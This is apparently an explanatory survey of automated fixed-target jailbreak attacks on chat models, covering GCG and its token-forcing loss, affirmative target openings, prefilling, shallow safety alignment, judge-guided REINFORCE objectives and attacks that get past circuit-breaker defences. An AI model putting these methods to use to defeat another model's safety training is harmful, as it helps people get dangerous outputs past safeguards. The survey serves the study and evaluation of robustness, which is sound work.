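# Jailbreak attacks with a fixed target: gradient and search methods, what they measure and what they miss

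## What it means to attack a model with a fixed target

A fixed-target attack on a language model is an automated search for an input that makes the model produce an output, or a kind of output, chosen in advance. Researchers mostly run these attacks on chat models trained to refuse harmful requests. The attacker specifies a request the model ought to refuse, or the exact words it ought never to produce. A program then tries inputs, from a few dozen to a few hundred thousand depending on the method, until one works or the program reaches a set limit. The best-known method is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*.

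### Tokens, refusals and access

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks a token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product. For a prompt x and a three-token reply:

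p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

Suppose a model, after some prompt, gives "Sure" a probability of 0.01, then "here" 0.5, then "is" 0.8, so the opening "Sure here is" has a probability of 0.004. An attacker who can read these probabilities can tell which of two prompts makes that opening more likely, even while the model refuses both.

In a chat product, the model receives the user's message inside a template that also contains the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and markers that show whose turn it is. The attacker can write anything in the message but cannot change the markers between it and the reply. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) stress this restriction in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, because some earlier attacks had assumed control of the text right before the model's output, which makes the attack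 much easier.

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, some of it harmful, so developers train them further to decline certain categories of request. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) calls the behaviours a model is trained to avoid "restricted behaviors". It defines a jailbreak attack as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a request for such behaviour by submitting a modified version of the request. In one example, GPT-4 refused to say what tools a person would need to cut down a stop sign, but answered a modified version of the question.

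Wei and colleagues proposed two reasons why jailbreaks work. Under "competing objectives", a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its safety training. Under "mismatched generalization", the model can understand a prompt that its safety training didn't cover. For example, a model can learn an unusual encoding from its general training without learning to refuse requests written in it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalization from compound attacks, which combine techniques that a model resists individually.

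An attacker's options depend on their access to the model. White-box access means having the model's weights, the numbers set in training. The attacker can use the weights to compute gradients, which estimate how the probability of a given output would change if the input changed slightly. Black-box access means sending inputs and reading outputs, which is all that outsiders can do with most commercial models. Some services fall in between because they also reveal token probabilities. An attacker with no access to the target model can develop an input on another model and hope it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. A paper's threat model specifies the attacker's access, the allowed inputs and the budget.

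### The definition and its two forms

The cleanest formal statement comes from Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, a public test suite for attacks and defences. Let G be a harmful goal, P a prompt, LLM(P) the model's reply, and JUDGE a function that decides whether the reply fulfils the goal. The attacker's task is then:

find P such that JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

The prompt P can be a sequence of tokens of any length. The search varies P while the goal and the judge stay fixed. Carlini and colleagues use a simpler version with no goal. Their judge is a function that checks a reply for words on a list, and an input succeeds if the function returns true. For a model that picks its words partly at random, they require the function to return true with a probability above some threshold. A target can thus be a sentence, a request, or any rule that can be applied to a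 finished text, as long as it is set beforehand. The formula also allows P to be a whole conversation, although *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) notes that most automated methods still optimise a single prompt.

The target usually takes one of two forms, and AdvBench, the test set that Zou and colleagues published with GCG, contains both. In the exact-string form, the attacker must make the model output one particular string. AdvBench has 500 harmful strings for this, between 3 and 44 tokens long. In the compliance form, the attacker has a request, and any reply that makes a reasonable attempt to carry it out counts as a success. AdvBench has 500 of these requests.

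For example, suppose a developer has trained a cooking assistant to refuse to explain how to make pancakes. An exact-string attack succeeds if the assistant outputs "Whisk two eggs into the flour" word for word, which a program can check by comparing tokens. A compliance attack succeeds if the assistant gives any pancake recipe, so someone has to decide whether a paragraph about batter with no quantities counts as one.

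Zou and colleagues tested both forms on 100 items each. Against Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model, GCG produced 88 of the exact strings and got compliance with 99 of the requests. An older search method, run for comparison, managed 25 strings and 95 requests. Both methods succeeded less often with strings than with requests on Vicuna, but against Llama-2-7B-Chat GCG did about equally well on both, with 57 strings and 56 requests. The string and compliance results are not quite comparable, because the string attacks could fill the user's entire message while the compliance attacks only added an adversarial suffix, a run of tokens after the request.

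In practice, an attack can combine the forms. Each of the 100 harmful entries in JailbreakBench pairs a request, called the goal, with an affirmative opening to a reply, called the target. An attack can search for an input that produces the opening, and the judge then checks whether the rest of the reply fulfils the goal. Here, producing the target string is a step towards fulfilling the goal, whereas in the exact-string form it is the attack's only aim.

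*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) makes the same distinction more generally. In "string elicitation", the search is for the prompt x that maximises p(y | x), the probability that the model outputs a given string y. In "rubric elicitation", a second model checks the reply against a criterion written in ordinary language. Even when the output is fixed, different kinds of prompt can produce it. For the paper's toy string, "over the lazy dog", a prompt can ask the model to repeat the phrase, or it can supply the first half of the familiar sentence about the fox and let the model finish.

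### Cases at the edge of the definition

The definition requires that someone fix the target in advance and that a program search over inputs. Many attacks that people call jailbreaks meet only one of these conditions.

A hand-written jailbreak has a target but no automated search. Such prompts remain important. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) used 28 jailbreaks, most of them written by experienced red-teamers, who attack a system for its developer or a government to find its weaknesses. Each jailbreak is a template into which a script automatically inserts the request, but the template does not change in response to the model's replies, so no search takes place. AutoDAN, a method from 2023, does search, because it starts from hand-written prompts and evolves them with a genetic algorithm. Some experiments combine automated search with rewriting by hand. When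 GCG failed on certain requests to GPT-3.5, one of its inventors reworded them by hand, spending at most 30 seconds on each, and got nearly all of them through. Those successes are evidence about GPT-3.5 but should not be credited to GCG.

A static list of harmful questions, sent unchanged, also lacks a search. It is a good baseline because models sometimes comply without any attack. In the 2023 experiments, GPT-4 complied with 8.0% of 388 plain harmful requests, and with 46.9% when Zou and colleagues tried several suffixes on each and counted any success, so the attack accounts for only the difference. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) also compares attack results with a baseline, and notes that developers can train on published prompts, which raises the scores without making the model more robust. A search is harder to train for because it generates new inputs for the model being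 tested, though its list of goals can also become outdated.

In a prompt injection, the attacker plants text in a web page or an email that a model will read on behalf of an honest user. Carlini and colleagues separate this "malicious third-party" from the malicious user of an ordinary jailbreak, but the definition of a fixed-target attack doesn't depend on who supplies the text. An injection qualifies if the attacker has a set goal and a program searches for the text to plant. Injections written by hand are excluded, like any other hand-written prompt. Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, ran a fixed-target injection against models that answer questions about a paragraph. They chose the false answers beforehand, such as "new york" for "where" questions and "january 2014" for "when" questions, and counted a success only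 when the model's answer matched exactly. On the model they searched against, the planted text worked for nearly half of the "who", "when" and "where" questions.

An open-ended conversation that happens to go wrong meets neither condition. *STAR* (2024), a study of red teaming, distinguishes red-teamers from ordinary users by their intent to elicit bad behaviour. Such a conversation may still reveal a fault, perhaps one that nobody had thought to list.

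AutoElicit, described in *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), is an awkward case between that and a proper attack. It tests agents that can operate a computer. For an ordinary task, it proposes a harm that could plausibly occur, makes small changes to the instruction and checks whether the agent causes harm. The proposed harm guides the search but is not a strict criterion of success, so a run can count even if the agent does some other damage. The target is fixed only in the loose sense that somebody decided in advance what damage in general looks like. Every automated search needs some test of success, and the narrower that test is, the better the term "fixed-target attack" fits.

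### How this differs from fooling an image classifier

Researchers had spent about a decade on a related problem in image recognition before chat models became common. *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, a plain-language account of GCG by Zou, Wang and colleagues, gives the usual example. An attacker changes the pixels of a photograph of a pig too slightly for a person to see, and the classifier labels it as some unrelated object. The change has to be small for the new label to be an error, because if the attacker painted an airliner over the pig, "airliner" would be the correct label.

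Early attacks on text classifiers inherited this rule. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) observe that changing "good" to "bad" in a film review changes its sentiment, so the label should change too. When they attacked a news classifier by altering characters, they changed at most 10% of a document's characters and avoided edits that produced another known word. People still classified the altered articles with a median accuracy of 85.71%, compared with 87.49% for the originals. When they replaced whole words in reviews, they required each replacement to have a similar meaning and the same part of speech. They found only 41 reviews, 2% of those the model had classified correctly, where swapping one or two words could change the model's label.

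Dangerous instructions in a chat model's reply are dangerous whatever prompt produced them, so the attacker doesn't need to preserve the meaning of an existing input. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), another test suite, compares this problem with the older one, in which the attacker perturbs an existing input within a bound and keeps its meaning. In the newer problem, which the paper calls automated red teaming, the attacker may build any input from scratch. Defensive training therefore has a different effect. Training a classifier against perturbations makes it smoother, so that neighbouring inputs receive the same label, while training a chat model against fixed-target attacks restricts what it will output at all.

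Their term for the newer problem, "unbounded", does not describe every experiment. Zou and colleagues limited GCG's search to 20 tokens, and Carlini and colleagues limited theirs to at most 30. Nobody checks whether GCG's 20 tokens mean anything, and they usually look like gibberish.

A jailbreak also differs from a classic adversarial example in that it elicits a capability rather than causing a mistake, as Wei and colleagues point out. When the cooking assistant is jailbroken into giving a pancake recipe, the recipe can be excellent. Research on the two problems still shares methods and a focus on worst cases, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) treats jailbreaks as adversarial examples for language models, a problem it describes as still unsolved.

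### From character swaps to chat models

The methods developed in a few steps from attacks on classifiers. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but tokens are discrete, so text has no direct equivalent of these small adjustments. HotFlip got around this by using the gradient to estimate which single-character swap would most increase the classifier's error, which took only one forward and one backward pass through the model. It did not yet have a fixed target, because it pushed the classifier away from the correct label and accepted any wrong one.

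Two years later, Wallace and colleagues used the gradient method to search for short token sequences that would make a model produce a chosen output whatever text accompanied them. Adding one word made a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another reverse its verdict on 99.43% of the sentence pairs that did follow. They had to relax the goal for GPT-2, which writes free text, because a fluent model continues whatever the user has written, so no sequence could force one specific sentence in every context. They instead sought output similar to a set of examples, and found that thirty hand-written statements were enough. Both forms of the target were therefore in use by 2019, with exact match for question answering and similar content for GPT-2.

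Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, used much the same search to find out what a model had learned, rather than to attack it. They looked for added tokens that would make the model fill in a blank with the right answer. With such tokens, the model RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91% accuracy and no further training. On a test of factual recall, their prompts got 43.3% of the answers right, against 34.1% for the best earlier single prompt. Shin and colleagues describe prompting as a lower bound on what a model knows, because a wrong answer may only mean that the prompt was poor.

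In June 2023, Carlini and colleagues tested the strongest text attacks of the day on chat models. One of them, ARCA, made GPT-2 produce the chosen toxic words in 84% of cases when the added tokens came after the user's question. It succeeded in only 8% of cases against Vicuna, which had been through safety training. But the attacks also failed on test cases that Carlini and colleagues had built so that a successful input was known to exist. The 8% figure is therefore better evidence that the attacks were weak than that the safety training worked. GCG, a newer attack, appeared in July 2023.

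### The claim about measurement and discovery

A common view is that these attacks are good for measuring the limits of a model's robustness but poor at finding new kinds of failure. When the requests, judge and budget are held constant, two models or two defences can be compared, and a success shows that the model can be made to produce the forbidden output. ICLR Blogposts' *do not write jailbreak papers* treats jailbreaks as evaluation tools in this sense, and observes that the field still tests robustness with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors. It urges researchers to look for new vulnerabilities and to stop publishing attacks that gain another 5% on known ones.

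A fixed-target search is arguably not discovery, because someone has to list the target behaviours before it can start. Li and colleagues argue that automated jailbreaking covers a narrow range of tasks, and that people have found many surprising behaviours by talking to models at length, which is expensive and hard to scale. *Discovering Jailbreaks via Curriculum of Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own method has a similar limit, since it could search for other rare behaviours only with a judge that can recognise them.

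An attack with a fixed target can give a misleading measure of a model's robustness, and it may reveal new failures. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 attacks from the literature on ten models, using AdvBench's requests. Against GPT-5.1, the attack success rate (the share of requests for which the judge counted the attack as successful) averaged 29.5% and ranged from 0% to 94% across attacks. Six attacks never succeeded, and a researcher who had used only one of those would have concluded that GPT-5.1 was very robust. A search may also find a new way to reach a known target, using an input that works for reasons nobody had suspected. Whether that is a new failure depends on whether one defines failures by their output, trigger or cause.

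## Turning a harmful output into something to optimise

An automated search needs a score to rank inputs. Whether the model refused is a poor score at the start of a search, because the model refuses nearly every input and the score can't distinguish between them. Most fixed-target attacks instead score an input by how probable it makes a chosen text, the target string, because almost any change to the input shifts that probability slightly.

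### The token-forcing loss

Write x for everything the model reads before it replies, including the attacker's tokens, and t₁, …, t_H for the tokens of the target string. Taking the logarithm of the target's probability turns the product of next-token probabilities into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a quantity to minimise:

L(x) = −log p(t₁ | x) − log p(t₂ | x, t₁) − … − log p(t_H | x, t₁, …, t_{H−1})

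This is the token-forcing loss. Zou and colleagues minimise it by changing only the adversarial suffix in x. The loss is zero when the model is certain to produce the target, and it has no upper limit. The input with the lowest loss is the one that makes the target most probable.

This example uses the cooking assistant that refuses to explain pancakes, and the target is the four tokens "Sure", ",", "here" and "is". The table compares two inputs, using natural logarithms and rounded entries.

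| Target token | Probability, input A | −log | Probability, input B | −log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.001 | 6.91 |
| , | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| here | 0.8 | 0.22 | 0.8 | 0.22 |
| is | 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.9 | 0.11 |
| Whole target | 0.324 | 1.13 | 0.000648 | 7.34 |

The two inputs differ only in how likely the assistant is to produce the first token. Under input B, it is just as likely to continue after "Sure", but it has a one in a thousand chance of producing "Sure".

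The loss calculates each later token's probability as if the earlier target tokens were already in place, so it can rank inputs wrongly. Suppose a third input gives "Sure" a probability of 0.4 and each later token 0.95. Its loss is 1.07, slightly better than input A's. But if "I" has the remaining probability of 0.6, software that always picks the likeliest token will begin the reply with "I", and the target will not appear. *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) adds a large penalty starting at the first position where the model's likeliest token differs from the target, which makes the search get the tokens right in order. The penalty made little difference to the final result. The attack succeeded on 80% of requests against Llama-2 with it and 77% without it.

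### From exact strings to affirmative openings

AdvBench's harmful strings average 16 tokens. Its requests, called "harmful behaviours", cover the same themes as the strings, including threats, misinformation, discrimination and cybercrime.

For the strings, the token-forcing loss measures exactly what the attacker wants. When Zou and colleagues tested the strings on Vicuna-7B, methods with lower losses succeeded more often. GCG succeeded most often, with an average final loss of 0.1, followed by an older method at 0.5. Two other methods, at 2.3 and 2.9, produced none of the strings.

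The behaviours are harder to turn into a loss, because many different replies would count as success. An attacker could write out one full harmful answer and use it as the target. Zou and colleagues decided against this because the model may be far more likely to give a different acceptable answer, and because a full answer fits only one request, whereas they wanted a universal input. *TAO-Attack* (2026) points out the more basic problem that an attacker doesn't know the exact harmful answer in advance.

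They solved this by targeting an affirmative opening that agrees to the request and repeats it, such as "Sure, here is how to make pancakes". The target leaves the rest of the reply open. Repeating the request matters because a search that aimed only for "Sure" might find a suffix telling the assistant to forget the pancakes and tell a joke, which would make "Sure" likely without producing a recipe. Carlini and colleagues had often needed to target only the first token when they attacked models that also accept images, but an attacker can adjust an image much more freely than a line of text.

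Asking a model to start its answer with "Sure, here's" is much less effective than searching for an input that forces that opening. When Zou and colleagues added this instruction to harmful requests, GPT-3.5's compliance rose from 1.8% to 5.7%, and GPT-4's from 8.0% to 13.1%.

Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, write down the loss an attacker would use if anyone could compute it. Let Y be the set of all replies that the judge would accept as harmful answers to the request. The ideal loss is then:

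−log Σ p(y | x), summed over every reply y in Y

The set Y contains far too many harmful replies to sum their probabilities. The token-forcing loss replaces Y with the set of all replies that begin with a given opening. This works to the extent that the two sets overlap, but some harmful replies begin differently and some replies with the right opening are harmless.

### Why an opening can carry the rest of the reply

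The overlap is large if a model that has started to agree usually goes on to comply. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that models often do, because safety training had mainly changed the first few tokens of a reply, a problem the paper calls "shallow safety alignment".

Refusals open in very similar ways. Given 330 harmful instructions, Llama-2-7B-Chat began with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. Qi and colleagues then took the base version of Llama-2-7B, which has no safety training, and started its replies with a refusal opening. This reduced the share of instructions that got harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the wording of the opening. A base model has already learned from ordinary text to continue a refusal once it has begun, so training can make the model look safe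 by teaching it a few opening words.

To check whether real safety training takes this shortcut, they compared chat models with their base versions at each token of a set of harmful answers. The next-token probabilities differed greatly over the first few tokens and much less after that. Input B in the table above is a simplified example of such a model, in which training has lowered the probability of "Sure" to 0.001 and left the probabilities of later tokens unchanged.

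A more direct test is prefilling, in which the experimenter writes the start of the model's reply and lets the model continue. This takes more control than an ordinary chat user has, but it isolates the effect of the opening. When Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat continued harmfully in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

They then trained the model further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and turns into a refusal. After this, prefilling succeeded less than 5% of the time. GCG's success rate fell from 36.5% to 18.4% on the same instructions, and from 65.6% to 19.0% on AdvBench. Since the extra training contained no adversarial suffixes, the drop is good evidence that GCG had been exploiting shallow training. GCG still succeeded on nearly a fifth of requests, so shallow training may not be the whole explanation.

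Qi and colleagues attribute the problem to the training data. People who write model replies for training don't start to help with a harmful request and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from scores on its own replies, a model that always opens with a refusal is almost never penalised for what it would have said after a different opening. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds a mathematical explanation. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", the base model already predicts the rest of the refusal confidently, and confident predictions yield small gradients, so training barely changes them. The theorem describes an idealised case because it assumes near-certain predictions, whereas the probabilities the paper reports late in a reply were around 0.5. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning*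 (2025) also attributes the problem to gradients concentrated on early tokens, but argues that this happens because early tokens affect every later prediction and therefore receive gradient from many terms of the training loss.

Models are also vulnerable later in a reply. Lyu and colleagues inserted a short harmful passage at a random position in refusals by Llama-2-7B-Chat and Gemma-2-9b-it, and the models produced harmful continuations more than 75% of the time. Training of the kind Qi and colleagues proposed helped only partly. With 50-token passages, the attack still succeeded 9.0% of the time at the start of a reply and 22.3% of the time at random positions. When Lyu and colleagues trained Llama-2 to recover from the worst of these insertions, the rate at random positions fell to 3.4%, and GCG's success on a separate set of requests fell from 34.5% to 2.5%.

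Openings still influence recent models, though a generic affirmation is no longer enough. Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, tested 23 kinds of prefilled opening on a wide range of open-weight models. Across six recent models, generic affirmations succeeded 19.6% of the time on average and affirmations that named the request succeeded 47.1% of the time, which supports repeating the request in the target. An attacker who could try every kind of opening succeeded on nearly all requests against most models, and on 75% against the more resistant Qwen3-Next Thinking.

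Some newer defences target the response's opening words. *INSEP* (2026) trains a model to refuse after affirmative openings drawn at random from a set of 86, whereas a narrower defence might use only one. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to assess the request and record a decision before it answers, so that safety no longer depends on a refusal phrase. Against such models, an attack that aims only for "Sure, here is" may fail for reasons that have little to do with other attacks.

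### Where the loss and the goal come apart

An attack can reach a low loss without producing a harmful output. In an example from *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025), GCG raised the probability of the target opening above 60% on Gemma 1.1 7B, but the model continued with a harmless, almost mocking reply. *Improved Techniques for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (Jia, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows a reply that reproduces the target opening and refuses in the next sentence.

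Zhu and colleagues measured how often this happens by running 800 GCG attacks on four models and labelling the replies by hand. As the final loss fell, outright refusals became rarer, but incomplete answers and unfaithful ones, such as sarcasm, replaced them. Even when the loss was low, more than 80% of the attacks failed. They then prefilled the opening, so that the result no longer depended on the search. The refusals disappeared, but the success rate rose little. Even a perfect search for "Sure, here is" would therefore mostly have failed on these models.

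Llama-2 and Gemma-2 each resisted about 90% of the attacks, but Llama-2 mostly refused, while Gemma-2 mostly started as the attacker wanted and then gave a useless answer. Zhu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained the newer models against the standard opening, which would mean that the target was failing partly because it was so well known.

A model can also answer harmfully while the loss is still high. Some of the successful replies that Geisler and colleagues collected began with a refusal but gave the answer anyway. In one run on Llama 3 8B, using their own objective, the model's most likely reply became harmful at step 17, and then the loss on the affirmative opening went back up. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) describes a related problem for universal inputs. A request that already succeeds can still add to the loss, so the average loss over many requests is a poor guide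 to how many succeed.

One problem is that attackers use the same opening for every model. Llama-3 usually starts a reply with "Here" and rarely with "Sure". When Zhu and colleagues changed "Sure, here" to "Here" in the targets and reran GCG, the attack reached lower losses and succeeded more often. A model with the same habit could give "Sure, here is" a loss of 7.34, as with input B, even while answering the request with "Here's a simple pancake recipe".

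A failed attack is therefore hard to interpret, because the model may be robust or the target may have been a bad one. Geisler and colleagues warn that treating low success under the affirmative objective as a measure of robustness could badly overestimate it. Experiments by Nurlanov and colleagues, who call the mismatch the "objective gap", give an idea of its size. Their search, using the ordinary loss and submitting one suffix per request, succeeded on 42% of requests against Llama-2, about the same as GCG. When they instead kept a varied set of candidates from the whole search and used a classifier to find those that produced harmful replies, success rose to about 80%. So in many of the apparent failures, the search had already produced a working suffix, but a useless one had a lower loss.

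### Choosing better openings

The simplest fix is to change the target's wording. Jia and colleagues added a clause in which the model describes its own output as harmful. On 50 AdvBench requests against Llama-2-7B-Chat, the clause alone raised GCG's success rate from 54% to 82%, but it also made the target harder to reach, increasing the average number of iterations from 510 to 955. Their full method, I-GCG, combines the clause with two improvements to the search, and it reached 100% in an average of 55 iterations.

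The clause mattered less once the search was better. With both search improvements and no clause, the attack succeeded on 92% of the 50 requests, and adding the clause made it succeed on the other four. Clauses that described the output as safe or secured scored 86% and 88%. That is two or three requests fewer than with no clause, a difference too small to show that a harmless-sounding clause makes the attack less successful.

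*TAO-Attack* keeps the standard opening but adds a second stage. Once the reply starts with something close to the target, the loss gains a term that penalises the continuation the model has just produced:

−log p(target | x) + β · log p(continuation | x, opening)

The number β sets the strength of the penalty. If the assistant writes "Sure, here is how to make pancakes" and then praises waffles, the second term pushes the search towards inputs that make that praise less likely. It doesn't favour any particular text in its place.

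Zhu and colleagues select openings separately for each model and request. They generate candidates with uncensored models, which no longer refuse, and rate each candidate in two ways. First, they prefill the target model's response with the candidate and count how often the model goes on to give a complete and faithful answer. Second, they compute the candidate's token-forcing loss before any attack, which indicates how easily a search could get the model to produce it. Longer openings tend to do better on the first measure and worse on the second, so the final score is a weighted combination of the two.

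Their method can also target several openings at once by adding the openings' probabilities before taking the logarithm. If an input gives one acceptable opening a probability of 0.2 and another 0.3, the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. A loss based on the first opening alone would be 1.61, even though the attacker would accept either.

The table shows GCG's results with the standard opening and with a single selected one. In both cases, GCG searched for a 20-token suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests. The success rates are lower than in most GCG studies, partly because the judge counted incomplete and unfaithful answers as failures.

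| Model and opening | Success | Refusal | Incomplete | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, standard | 13.0% | 72.3% | 0.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, selected | 24.0% | 70.0% | 0.0% | 6.0% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, standard | 12.8% | 45.6% | 22.1% | 19.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, selected | 54.6% | 23.7% | 4.1% | 17.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, standard | 16.8% | 48.3% | 16.8% | 18.1% |
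| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, selected | 45.0% | 18.0% | 4.0% | 33.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, standard | 11.2% | 4.0% | 17.0% | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B-IT, selected | 42.0% | 17.0% | 6.0% | 35.0% |

Selected openings raised success on all four models and sharply reduced incomplete answers on the three newer ones. Unfaithful answers didn't always fall, and on Llama-3.1 they nearly doubled. When GCG optimised the entire prompt rather than just a suffix, success on Llama-3 rose from 14.1% with the standard opening to 79.5% with a selected one.

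Doubling the suffix to 40 tokens tests the diagnosis by giving the search more tokens to optimise. With the standard opening, the extra tokens barely helped on the newer models, and on Gemma-2 the success rate fell from 11.2% to 9.5%. With selected openings, the rate rose by 9 to 15 percentage points on all three models, so a stronger search is of little use until the target is right. Zhu and colleagues used the same judge to select the openings and to count the successes, which is a reason for caution, although they found similar improvements with three other judges.

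### Scoring the reply itself

Even a well-chosen opening is a guess about how a harmful reply will begin. Geisler and colleagues drop the guess and let the model produce whole replies, which a judge scores from 0 to 1 for harmfulness. The search looks for the input x that gives the highest average score:

maximise E[R(y)], where y is a reply sampled from p(· | x) and R(y) is the judge's score

If the judge's scores are accurate probabilities, this average is the probability that the model answers harmfully, which is the attacker's original objective.

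Getting a gradient is difficult because sampling a reply involves picking tokens, and the picks don't change smoothly with the input. Geisler and colleagues use REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement learning method, which samples a few replies and weights each one by its score minus the average score of the others. Suppose the cooking assistant produces two refusals that score 0 and a recipe that scores 0.9. The recipe gets a weight of 0.9, and each refusal gets 0 minus the average of 0 and 0.9, or −0.45. The next change to the input should therefore make the recipe more probable and the refusals less so.

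At the start of an attack, almost every sampled reply is a refusal, so the scores give the search no direction. The method therefore seeds its set of replies with the affirmative opening used in earlier attacks. It also includes a random reply, the model's most likely reply and, once the search has found one, a harmful reply. If it used only the affirmative opening and always scored it 1, it would be the same as the ordinary token-forcing attack.

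On 200 requests from HarmBench, GCG with this objective succeeded on 73% against Llama 3 8B, compared with 35% with the affirmative opening. Success rose from 32% to 56% on Llama 2 7B and from 63% to 87% on Gemma 1.1 7B. The improvement was smaller with projected gradient descent, another search method, where success on Llama 2 7B rose from 17% to 22%.

Geisler and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3 protected by circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal processing when it begins to produce harmful content. The affirmative objective succeeded on only 2% of requests, so a test that used only "Sure, here is" would have made the defence look nearly unbreakable. REINFORCE succeeded on 23%. When they replaced the seed with harmful replies already obtained from the unprotected model, success reached 50%, measured only on the requests for which they had such replies.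 The ordinary loss reached 14% with openings selected by the method of Zhu and colleagues.

Later attacks depend even less on a prepared target. *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack* (2025) adapts its targets to the model under attack and scores candidates for relevance and usefulness as well as harm, because a reply can sound harmful without being useful. *ECHO* (2026) has no affirmative target. It scores the attacked model's replies with a small model trained to imitate three larger judges on 29,744 replies from real attacks, and it needs neither gradients nor token probabilities. In attacks like these, the judge's criterion becomes the fixed target.

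A search guided by a judge may find replies that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. A token-forcing loss can also be a bad proxy for harm, but anyone can check whether the model produced the target string. This risk applies to the work of Geisler and colleagues, who used the same HarmBench judge to guide GCG and to count its successes. They looked through random samples of the replies and saw no systematic problem, although the model with circuit breakers often started to stutter towards the end of its answers.

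## Searching for tokens with gradients

There are too many possible suffixes for an attacker to test them all and keep the one with the lowest loss. Llama-2, for example, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. A full run of GCG tests 256,000 of them.

Tokens can't change by small amounts as pixels can, so GCG and similar methods use the gradient only to estimate which token replacements might help, then test some of them. Continuous methods instead search over blends of tokens, which can change gradually, and later convert the blends back into real tokens.

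### Estimating the effect of a swap

A language model first represents a token as a one-hot vector, a list of 32,000 numbers that are all 0 except for a 1 in that token's place. It turns this into an embedding, a shorter list of numbers learned in training. The rest of the computation is smooth, so the loss has a gradient with respect to these numbers, even though values between those of real tokens don't correspond to any text.

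HotFlip, the 2017 attack on text classifiers, was built on this gradient. Swapping token a for token b changes one entry of the one-hot vector from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. Ebrahimi and colleagues therefore estimated the change in loss as the gradient's entry for b minus its entry for a. *TAO-Attack* derives the same estimate in terms of embeddings:

estimated change in loss = g · (e_b − e_a)

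Here e_a and e_b are the two tokens' embeddings, and g is the gradient of the loss at the current embedding. The estimate is a first-order approximation, which treats the loss as linear around the current token. One forward and one backward pass through the model give g for every position. After that, each estimate takes only a little arithmetic, whereas computing the true loss takes another forward pass for every swap.

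The table shows an invented example in which each embedding has only two numbers. The cooking assistant's suffix contains the token "chair", with embedding (1, 0), and the gradient there is (−2, 1). Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the move and the steepest downhill direction, so 1 would mean the two directions are the same.

| Replacement | Embedding | Estimated change in loss | Alignment | True change in loss |
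|---|---|---|---|---|
| please | (2, 0) | −2 | 0.89 | −1.6 |
| whisk | (4, 3) | −3 | 0.32 | +0.9 |
| oven | (1, −1) | −1 | 0.45 | −1.2 |

"Whisk" has the best estimate but makes the loss worse, because its embedding is far from that of "chair" and a slope measured at one point is unreliable for predicting the loss at distant points. *GlitchMiner* (2024), a method for finding tokens that models mishandle, raises this objection to both AutoPrompt and GCG and argues that they compensate by testing large batches. GlitchMiner instead searches close to the current token. *TAO-Attack* first keeps the tokens with the best alignment and then considers the size of the estimated drop, so it would prefer "please" in the example.

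*ADAPT* (2026) measured how well the gradient estimate works in a search for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model. With an accurate estimate, the swaps that lowered the loss would mostly have been those ranked highest. Among the swaps that GCG proposed, however, the improvements were spread almost evenly across the ranks. Among swaps proposed without the gradient, the highest-ranked tokens accounted for a disproportionate share of the improvements, but rank made little difference in the middle of the ranking. The estimate also favoured certain common tokens and undervalued others that would have helped. It is therefore useful for filtering candidates but poor for choosing the single best swap.

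### One step of GCG

GCG uses the estimate as a filter. Zou and colleagues ran it with 20 free tokens for 500 steps. Each step changes one token:

1. One forward and one backward pass give an estimate for every token at every position, which makes 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible single swaps.
2. At each of the 20 positions, GCG keeps the 256 tokens with the best estimates, leaving 5,120 candidates.
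3. It draws 512 candidates at random, each time picking a position and then one of the tokens kept there.
4. It runs the model on all 512 resulting suffixes, calculates their true losses and keeps the suffix with the lowest.

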